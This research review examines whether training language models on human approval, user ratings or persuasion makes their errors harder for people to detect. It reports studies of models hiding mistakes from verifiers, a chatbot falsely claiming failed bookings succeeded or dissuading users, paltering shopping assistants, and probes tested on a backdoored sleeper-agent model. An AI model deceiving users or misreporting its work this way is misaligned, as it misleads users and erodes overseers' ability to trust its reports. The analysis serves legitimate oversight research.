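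In debates, more persuasive advisers instead led the same kind of judge to more accurate verdicts, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with skill. Mistakes by the study's human judges help explain the difference. In 74% of their mistakes with a single adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. The adviser quoted real passages that seemed to support its case and left out contradicting ones, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to quote.

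Twenty-one people judged 47 questions in the main human test. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% for people who got no help. By the formula, 78% accuracy means the judges accepted at most 44% of the wrong advice, and less if they also rejected some right advice.

These people saw only heavily optimized arguments from GPT-4-Turbo, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the optimization. A separate test used weaker advisers, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. People found both less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and they judged debates between them less accurately. This is only partial evidence about optimization, because the two tests used different models and different questions.

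People's results were very similar for the stronger and weaker advisers, even though AI judges had rated the two so far apart that the stronger one should win about 69% of debates between them. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them. This is also a reason for caution about Kirchner and colleagues' pilot result, because an error that fools a small verifier may not fool a person.

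### Later tests with people

Two later studies compared the same arrangements using human judges. They prompted the advisers to be persuasive or to argue a side but did not optimize them against a judge, so the studies measure how current models argue for an assigned position.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4-Turbo. Across all their experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two people in 80.

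People may have followed the adviser despite that flat result. The adviser argued for the right claim in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge who always believed it would also score 50%. Separating the sessions by whether the adviser argued for the right or wrong claim would show how much wrong advice people accepted.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar result for factual claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single adviser. Debate had less consistent effects on Carro and colleagues' AI judges, raising the accuracy of GPT-5.2 but appearing to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4.

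### How hard the errors can get, and how common they are

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover gives a rough idea of how hard errors can become to catch. It gained reward when a wrong solution convinced the verifier and lost reward when a correct one did, so all of its training went into hiding mistakes. A model in ordinary RLHF can often win approval by being right, so its wrong answers should usually be easier to catch than the sneaky prover's, given the same model, verifier and amount of training.

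This is only a rough upper range for people. The prover never trained against human verdicts, and one that did might learn to make errors that people miss but a small model catches. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve with more time.

Neither design shows how often such errors arise when nobody asks for them. The sneaky prover is wrong nearly all the time because it is rewarded only for wrong answers, and Khan and colleagues' advisers argue for wrong answers half the time because the researchers assign those answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a more natural arrangement, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer it defends. The share of wrong advice then depends on how often the adviser itself is mistaken.

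Asking a model to deceive is also much less effective than training it to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to difficult science questions and instructions to defend a wrong one. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When the instructions added that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9.1%. The paper cautions that these two strategies don't cover what a prover that adapts to the checker could do. Kirchner and colleagues' prover adapted to its checker, and in the early rounds its wrong solutions eventually scored as high as correct ones. The tasks and models differ, but a reviewer could catch a far smaller share of errors that survived training against a checker than of errors that a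 model wrote on request.

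## Does training on user ratings or persuasion have the same effect?

Developers can train a model on the ratings of paid annotators or on the reactions of ordinary users. Annotators are told to assess each answer, and the company can check their work. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may only mean that the answer was pleasing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important. Their criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment concerns training on annotators' ratings, but they accept that optimizing for users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

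Experiments that train models on user ratings or persuasion mostly find that the models make more false or unsupported statements. Few test whether people also get worse at noticing such statements, which Wen and colleagues measured.

### Why a user's approval is weaker evidence

A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer is right only if raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, half of a model's answers are right. If annotators approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 69% chance of being right. If users approve 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% chance without a rating.

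Users might approve that many wrong answers because they often ask about things they don't know. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons. People like to have their views confirmed, they may rate advice before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf.

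Annotators share some of these weaknesses. But a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's messages reveal a lot about that user, so a model can learn to treat users differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

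OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

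Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

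The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training makes a model more pleasing and less honest, the change will look like an improvement in a test of whether users like the model.

OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release, after monitoring early use and users' feedback. Someone who could look across many conversations could therefore notice the sycophancy, even if individual users enjoyed it. OpenAI's account gives no figures for false statements or for how many users noticed them. It also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes, so the case is better evidence of what approval tests miss than of what caused the behaviour.

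### Simulated users and a failed booking

In a controlled study, Williams and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but its booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged the user from making the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

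The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking. Like the reviewers in the warehouse example, the filter removed the visible flaws and left the hidden ones. A traveller who was told a false booking had succeeded will eventually discover that there is no ticket, but one who was talked out of a trip because of a software error may never learn the reason.

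In another setting, which resembled therapy, some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a user from that group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behavior, because the chatbot's scores in this case were no different from the original model's.

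Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn from such users, but not how many real users rate answers this way. They measured how often misleading or harmful behaviour occurred, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and did not test whether people could detect it. They cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence about real people, describing it as a probably conservative estimate. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of that study, which makes this support weaker than it seemed in 2024.

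### An assistant with facts the customer can't see

None of the reading experiments gave the model the full story while withholding it from the reward model. Two papers by overlapping teams study a similar setup in an online shop. An AI assistant can see a table of each product's features, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else.

In the earlier paper, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models on the preferences of customers simulated by a larger Llama model. The customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their purchases served them worse.

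The later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the trained models told customers. It used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
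|---|---:|---:|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three versions were equally common, these figures imply that the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. If it had claimed the feature every time, the figure would have been 33%, so its claims had become almost useless to a customer.

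Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement being true as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech that is indifferent to truth:

 index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

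This blurs the line between approval-shaped and strategic errors. Unlike the robot arm, the shopping assistant was given the right answer and could often repeat it when asked a multiple-choice question. Its false claims came from training on customers' satisfaction, not from ignorance. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, but the result suggests that a reviewer could learn something by asking the same model the question in another way.

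The assistant also relied more on paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A customer who checks whether each statement is true will not catch this. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of the customer's decision, holding the other kinds constant. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims hardly changed.

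The effects were much weaker outside shopping. Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios but by only about 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge labelled the misleading language, and its labels usually matched those of the majority of human raters. But the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, perhaps because people are bad at recognising this kind of language or because the categories are vague.

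### Ratings given after the consequences

The *RLHS* paper also tested a remedy. Instead of rating the assistant straight after the conversation, the simulated customer first decides what to buy and learns from a simulation whether the product meets their needs. In simplified form, the two ratings depend on these sums:

 immediate rating: Σ b(s) × U(s)

 rating after the outcome: Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible fact about the world, such as a television having 8K resolution, and U(s) is how good the customer's decision is if s is true. b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after hearing the advice, and P(s) is the probability of s in the simulation. The assistant can raise the immediate rating just by changing the customer's beliefs, but it can raise the later rating only by leading the customer to a better decision.

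Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training with 200 real people, 100 using each assistant. The value of a decision was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on the price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
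| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. Their satisfaction before then had no significant correlation with the value of the decision when they used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but it did when they used the other assistant.

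This comes close to measuring whether real people notice bad advice, and the participants apparently didn't. But they couldn't look up the products' features, and nobody asked them to look for errors. The study also had no group that used the original model, so it can't show whether training on immediate ratings made bad advice harder to notice.

The remedy worked in a shop where one fact decides whether a purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold in several stages will need more elaborate simulations. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to distort what customers believe, because its words don't affect the simulated outcome. That seems right, but training could still favour choices whose faults the simulation leaves out. In the warehouse example, a simulation without soil data would show every warehouse with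 weak foundations staying up.

### Winning over simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win an audience's support, rather than to earn high service ratings from simulated customers as in the shop. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each chose between two versions of a message, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the winners. The models were given the product description, candidate biography or news article and told to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages.

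After training, one pitch included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A customer who reads only the pitch has no reason to doubt this. Based on GPT-4o's checks of the messages against their sources, harmful content, including false claims and populist rhetoric, became more common in nine out of ten comparisons.

Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. Under one training method, false content in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. In the same task, Llama's false content fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

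The paper's headline comparison for sales also combines results from two training methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with that 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The consistent direction of the results across most comparisons is better evidence than any of these percentages.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This comparison measures how persuasive the pitches were, not whether people could detect false claims in them. Since GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches, false claims can't explain most of the preference.

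### Persuading real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these training experiments. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI models and measured how much their opinions changed. They used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted which replies would change a person's mind. They then used the reward model to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates, a method called best-of-n sampling.

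For two Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no significant effect on persuasion.

The researchers found a larger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the training, so this is not evidence that training for persuasion caused the drop.

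Persuasion increased with the number of claims a fact-checker could test, but it doesn't seem to have depended on those claims being false. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think inaccuracy may be a by-product of packing more information into a conversation.

In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly six or seven false claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one on average. Someone trying to catch every false claim in the more persuasive conversations would also have about four times as many claims to check.

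A newer study suggests that people rarely notice inaccurate claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models were instructed to persuade with information but had no special training for it. Afterwards, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

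These people gave their overall impression of a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A reviewer with sources and time to check individual claims should do better. The AI's speed may also have made checking harder, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and pace of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so persuasive models aren't necessarily inaccurate.

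### More errors or better-hidden errors

The table separates what these experiments found about false content from what they found about people's ability to notice it.

| Study | Source of the training feedback | False or misleading content | Did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Increased | Not tested |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | Simulated customers | Increased | Not tested |
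| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS* | Simulated customers | Real people made worse decisions than with the remedy | Early satisfaction did not track the value of their decisions |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | Increased in nine of ten comparisons | Not tested; real people preferred the trained model's pitches |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Real changes of opinion | Increased slightly with reward-model selection | Not tested |
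| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | None; instructions only | Varied between models | Ratings of dishonesty barely tracked accuracy |

None of these studies compares how often people catch a model's errors before and after training, so none repeats Wen and colleagues' main finding. They are evidence of a different danger, that errors become more common. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the number of errors stayed about the same and people missed a larger share. In the shop, false claims about products that lacked a feature became almost six times as common. The share that customers missed would have had to fall by over 80% for them to be misled no more often than before.

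If false claims only became more common, a detection rate from before training would still apply afterwards. The growing harm from paltering suggests that the errors themselves changed too, in which case the old rate could be too high.

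## Do results on one kind of error carry over to the other, and how could a study tell?

Most of the tests of human reviewers used planted or natural errors. Their results apply to approval-shaped errors only if success at catching one kind of error predicts success at catching another. Wen and colleagues tested something close to this with an automatic detector instead of people, and its success did not carry over. Software engineers have spent longer studying a similar question, whether tests that catch artificial faults also catch real ones, and their results are more encouraging.

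### A detector that worked on planted flaws

The detector was a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used one in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions.

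The probe comes from just two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, but the AI answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other gives a direction, and the probe scores a new program by how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed program gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three flawed programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The flawed program scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

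MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe reached 99.3% on the sleeper agent. This figure is not a detection rate, which would depend on the score threshold for raising an alarm.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve the probe before using it on their own model. They added a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

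### Why the probe may have failed

Wen and colleagues suggest that misleading behaviour that emerges from training can be inherently different from misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose. They recommend testing detectors on the emergent kind.

Another explanation is that their model had no internal representation of its programs being wrong. The sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour, switched by a trigger, and its activations could show which mode it is in without containing any information about a particular bug. A model trained to pass two easy tests has no such switch. If it writes a faulty program and its activations contain no information about the fault, a probe can't detect it. The same would be true of many natural errors.

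Running the probe on wrong programs that the model wrote before RLHF would help separate these explanations. If the probe failed on those too, the failure would have little to do with training on approval. The tasks also differed, since the sleeper agent wrote code with security holes and Wen and colleagues' model solved programming puzzles.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how much a probe can depend on whether the model's answers vary. They asked models factual questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated the model's original wrong answer. They trained probes on right and wrong answers, with equal numbers of self-consistent and other errors.

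With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on trivia and tested on science questions had an AUROC of 90.8% for errors that varied between samples but 72.9% for self-consistent errors. A method that looks for disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 88.2% for the varying errors and 46.1% for the self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. So asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to catch mistakes it makes consistently.

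Also reading a second model's activations raised the figure from 72.9% to 82.9%. Models tend to differ in which mistakes they make consistently. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong.

Tan and colleagues did not compare models before and after training on approval, but their results make the second explanation more plausible, because probes lost accuracy without any such training. The results also don't rule out a better probe, since theirs did much better than chance even on self-consistent errors. That may be because it was trained on right and wrong answers, while the original method was trained on a question about being helpful.

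Approval-shaped errors may differ in whether a probe can catch them. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* could often give the right answer when asked in another way, so a probe might well catch its false claims. Wen and colleagues' programming model may not have been able to produce a better answer, so a probe might miss its errors.

### Artificial and real faults in software

Software engineers plant errors on a much larger scale. They automatically generate copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign turned into a minus. A set of tests' mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. Real faults are scarce and hard to collect, so researchers often use this score as a substitute for the share of real faults that the tests would catch.

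Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and with faults that experienced engineers had planted by hand. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each of eight programs. The mutants were about as easy to catch as real faults, but the hand-planted faults were harder to catch.

Of the eight programs, only the one from the European Space Agency had real faults (38 of them). The hand-planted faults were all in the other seven, which were much smaller. Andrews and colleagues could therefore compare real and hand-planted faults only indirectly, by comparing each kind with mutants made in the same way for every program.

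According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), hand-planted faults can make a set of tests look weaker than it is. Saunders and colleagues' human reviewers caught 27% of deliberately hidden flaws. If the same effect applies to people, that figure would understate how well the reviewers catch natural errors, but it could still overstate how well they catch errors shaped by optimizing for human approval.

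In a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether mutants resemble individual real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared a set of tests that missed it with the same set after a developer had added or strengthened a test to expose it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the improved set also caught more mutants.

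This was true of 73% of the faults. For the other 27%, the mutation score would not have shown that the tests had improved. Better rules for making mutants could cover some of these, but 17% of all the faults had no suitable mutant, mostly because the whole algorithm was wrong. In one, a program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero, but computer arithmetic can produce a zero there even when neither number is zero. A small random edit is unlikely to reproduce that mistake.

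Just and colleagues found that sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they compared the sets only on code that both ran. But they did not control for the number of tests, and a larger set usually catches more of both. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that the correlation became weak among sets of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Even so, the sets with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

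These findings suggest that a correlation between human reviewers' scores on planted and natural errors may reflect only effort, since people who spend longer on each item will probably catch more errors of every kind. They also suggest that planted errors can help improve a reviewer even if they don't give an accurate detection rate.

The evidence doesn't automatically extend to new kinds of program either. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes strong support for mutants in traditional software, but says nobody had systematically checked whether they represent real faults in deep-learning systems.

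Approval-shaped errors are a further step away from the real faults in Just and colleagues' collection. Those faults had escaped the developers' earlier tests, but no system had been searching for faults that the tests would miss. Somebody had also later found them, and the researchers kept only those that a test could reproduce, so the collection leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Finally, how clear or confident code looks may affect a person's judgment of it, but doesn't change a test's result.

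### Planted errors that look more real than real ones

*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why planting errors that experts find realistic isn't enough to avoid these problems.

Researchers asked five language models to write programs with the kinds of logical error that students make, for 37 beginners' Java exercises. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, using a procedure in which it criticised and revised its own errors. Two of the researchers then judged 196 of its programs and 205 by real students, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 (highly artificial) to 5 (highly authentic), the model's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' 3.78.

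The model's errors were tidier than the students'. The model was told to put exactly one logical error in each program, and 68% of its programs had a faulty condition or mishandled a boundary case, compared with 37% of the students' programs. A residual category, which included wrong strategies and several mistakes at once, held 28% of the students' programs and 7% of the model's. The rating scale gave higher scores to errors that looked like a single recognisable misconception, so a textbook mistake scored better than the confused errors students often make.

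The judges also mistook 83.7% of the model's programs for human work. Keramati and colleagues don't give the matching figure for the students' programs, so part of that rate could come from a tendency to answer "human" whoever wrote the program. Only one person judged each program in the main study, which makes the individual ratings less certain.

The judges knew that every program was wrong, so these results don't measure detection. They do show that a set of errors can score high on realism and still be unrepresentative. The imitation also got worse on exercises where students needed more attempts. If that holds more widely, planted errors will be least representative on difficult work, where people most need to know how reliable their reviewers are.

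### What a fair comparison would need

A better study would have the same people judge several kinds of error on the same tasks. It could collect the flawed outputs like this:

| Source of flawed outputs | Kind of error | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only by imitation | Natural | Gives the starting false positive rate |
| The same model after light, moderate and heavy training on approval | Increasingly approval-shaped | Tests whether people miss more as optimization increases |
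| The same model after equally long training on true correctness | Natural | Tests whether long training alone makes errors harder to catch |
| Correct outputs with an inserted flaw | Planted | Tests whether an easily made test set predicts the other results |

The study has to start with a model that hasn't been trained on human approval, which rules out ordinary chatbots. That model and the reward model both need enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the study would repeat the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found in the reading experiments. In tasks that involve an argument, the control should reward good arguments as well as correct answers.

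Testing several levels of approval training is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. If approval training causes the problem, the false positive rate should generally rise as training increases. Each level also needs more than one training run, because runs can differ by chance, as Chandna and colleagues' reruns did. Adding reviewers would not reveal these differences between runs.

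Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an output or whether somebody planted a flaw in it. Wen and colleagues hid the source and never gave anyone the same question twice, and both precautions are worth keeping. Their reviewers also practised on ten examples first. If practice examples contain only natural errors, people may learn to look for those, so the examples should include either every kind of flaw under study or none of them.

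A study also has to include correct outputs, so that the researchers can see whether a reviewer has become better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious.

This design would also show whether people who catch more planted errors catch more approval-shaped ones. Testing this requires many reviewers. With ten, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers should also record how long each reviewer spends, because the software correlation weakened when Papadakis and colleagues held the number of tests constant.

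### How large the study would have to be

Suppose the study compares two groups of flawed outputs, with false positive rates p₁ and p₂. The usual targets are 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If all the judgements are independent, each group needs approximately

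 n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

flawed outputs. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two targets.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 107 flawed outputs per group. Detecting a rise half as large, from 29.6% to 38.75%, takes about 420, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

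Judgements are not fully independent, since some reviewers are more trusting than others. If each reviewer judges m flawed outputs, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the required number is multiplied by

 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 judgements per reviewer and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The last column of the table includes an equal number of sound outputs, at ten minutes per review.

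| Rise in false positive rate | Flawed outputs per group, if independent | After multiplying by 2.2 | Total review time for two groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 29.6% to 47.9% | 107 | about 236 | about 157 hours |
| 29.6% to 38.75% | about 420 | about 920 | about 613 hours |

For comparison, Wen and colleagues report that their reading and programming experiments together took 150 hours of human study. Each additional row or level of training in the proposed design would need another group.

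The factor of 2.2 applies if each reviewer sees flawed outputs from only one group. If every reviewer judges both groups, a trusting reviewer raises both rates and affects the difference less, so a smaller study may be enough. The study would still need some allowance for differences between reviewers if the effect of training varies widely among them. Using the same tasks in both groups can also help, because a hard task then affects both rates.

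The original programming experiment had about 100 wrong programs from each model, which was roughly enough to detect the rise it found. If the true rise were half as large, the experiment would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting it, by the simple formula. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, so a follow-up would ideally be large enough to detect the smaller rise.

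Showing that results do carry over is even harder, because a study may find no significant difference only because it was too small. To estimate the difference between two rates near 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs about 645 flawed outputs per group, even if the judgements are independent.

### What matching on severity can hide

Smaller bugs are harder to catch, so a fair comparison should match bugs for severity, for example by pairing wrong programs that fail a similar share of a thorough set of tests. If people still miss more of the trained model's bugs, a difference in severity can't be the reason.

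But training may make errors harder to catch because the ones it leaves are smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers miss 10% of programs that fail most tests and 50% of those that fail only a few, both before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong programs that fail most tests | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong programs that fail only a few | 40 | 90 |
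| Wrong programs that reviewers miss | 26 | 46 |

The false positive rate rises from 26% before training to 46% after. Matching would leave 10 pairs of programs that fail most tests and 40 pairs that fail a few. Reviewers would miss 21 of the 50 programs in each group, so the difference would disappear. But the 26% rate would still badly underestimate the rate after training.

Matching also discards errors that have no counterpart. If approval training produces a new kind of serious flaw, the starting model's errors may include nothing similar to pair it with, and the study would then exclude the cases it was meant to examine.

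The measure of severity can also mislead. The insecure check for files in /safedir might pass almost every test and so count as a minor flaw, even though an attacker needs only the one case it gets wrong. Asking people to rate severity doesn't fully solve this, because they may underrate a flaw for the same reason reviewers miss it.

The researchers should therefore publish the false positive rates with and without matching, and the number of errors they couldn't match. The rate without matching is the one to use for predicting how many of a model's errors will get past review. The rate with matching helps explain why, by showing whether errors of similar severity have become harder to spot.

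## What are today's most capable models optimized against, and what errors does that leave?

Companies train their most capable models on a mix of automatic tests, grading models and human preferences. There is strong evidence that these models exploit automatic checks, but less evidence that the resulting errors also mislead people. No developer has shown that training on human approval causes these errors.

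### What developers reward

Developers disclose little about the mix of rewards they use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before it answers. Its training section doesn't list the rewards, though the card mentions a penalty for cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI said it combined rewards for correctness, safety and users' approval. Anthropic's account of its training hardly changes from model to model, and the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training summary for its newest models.

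The table shows the main kinds of reward and an error that each can leave behind.

| Reward | What earns it | An error that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The program passes its tests, or the answer matches a known one | A bug in a case the tests leave out |
| Grading model with written criteria | The answer appears to meet each criterion | A claim the grader can't verify, such as "I checked every file" |
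| Human preference | People, or a model of their choices, prefer the answer | A confident report of unfinished work |

A piece of work can contain both grader-shaped and approval-shaped errors. For example, when an AI agent writes a program and then summarises what it did, tests can check the program, but a person may see only the summary.

How much an automatic check misses depends on the task. Formal proofs are among the most strictly checked, because a program verifies every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The program would reject a false step in such a proof, but an error could survive if the formal statement didn't match the theorem. Ordinary software tests are less strict because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

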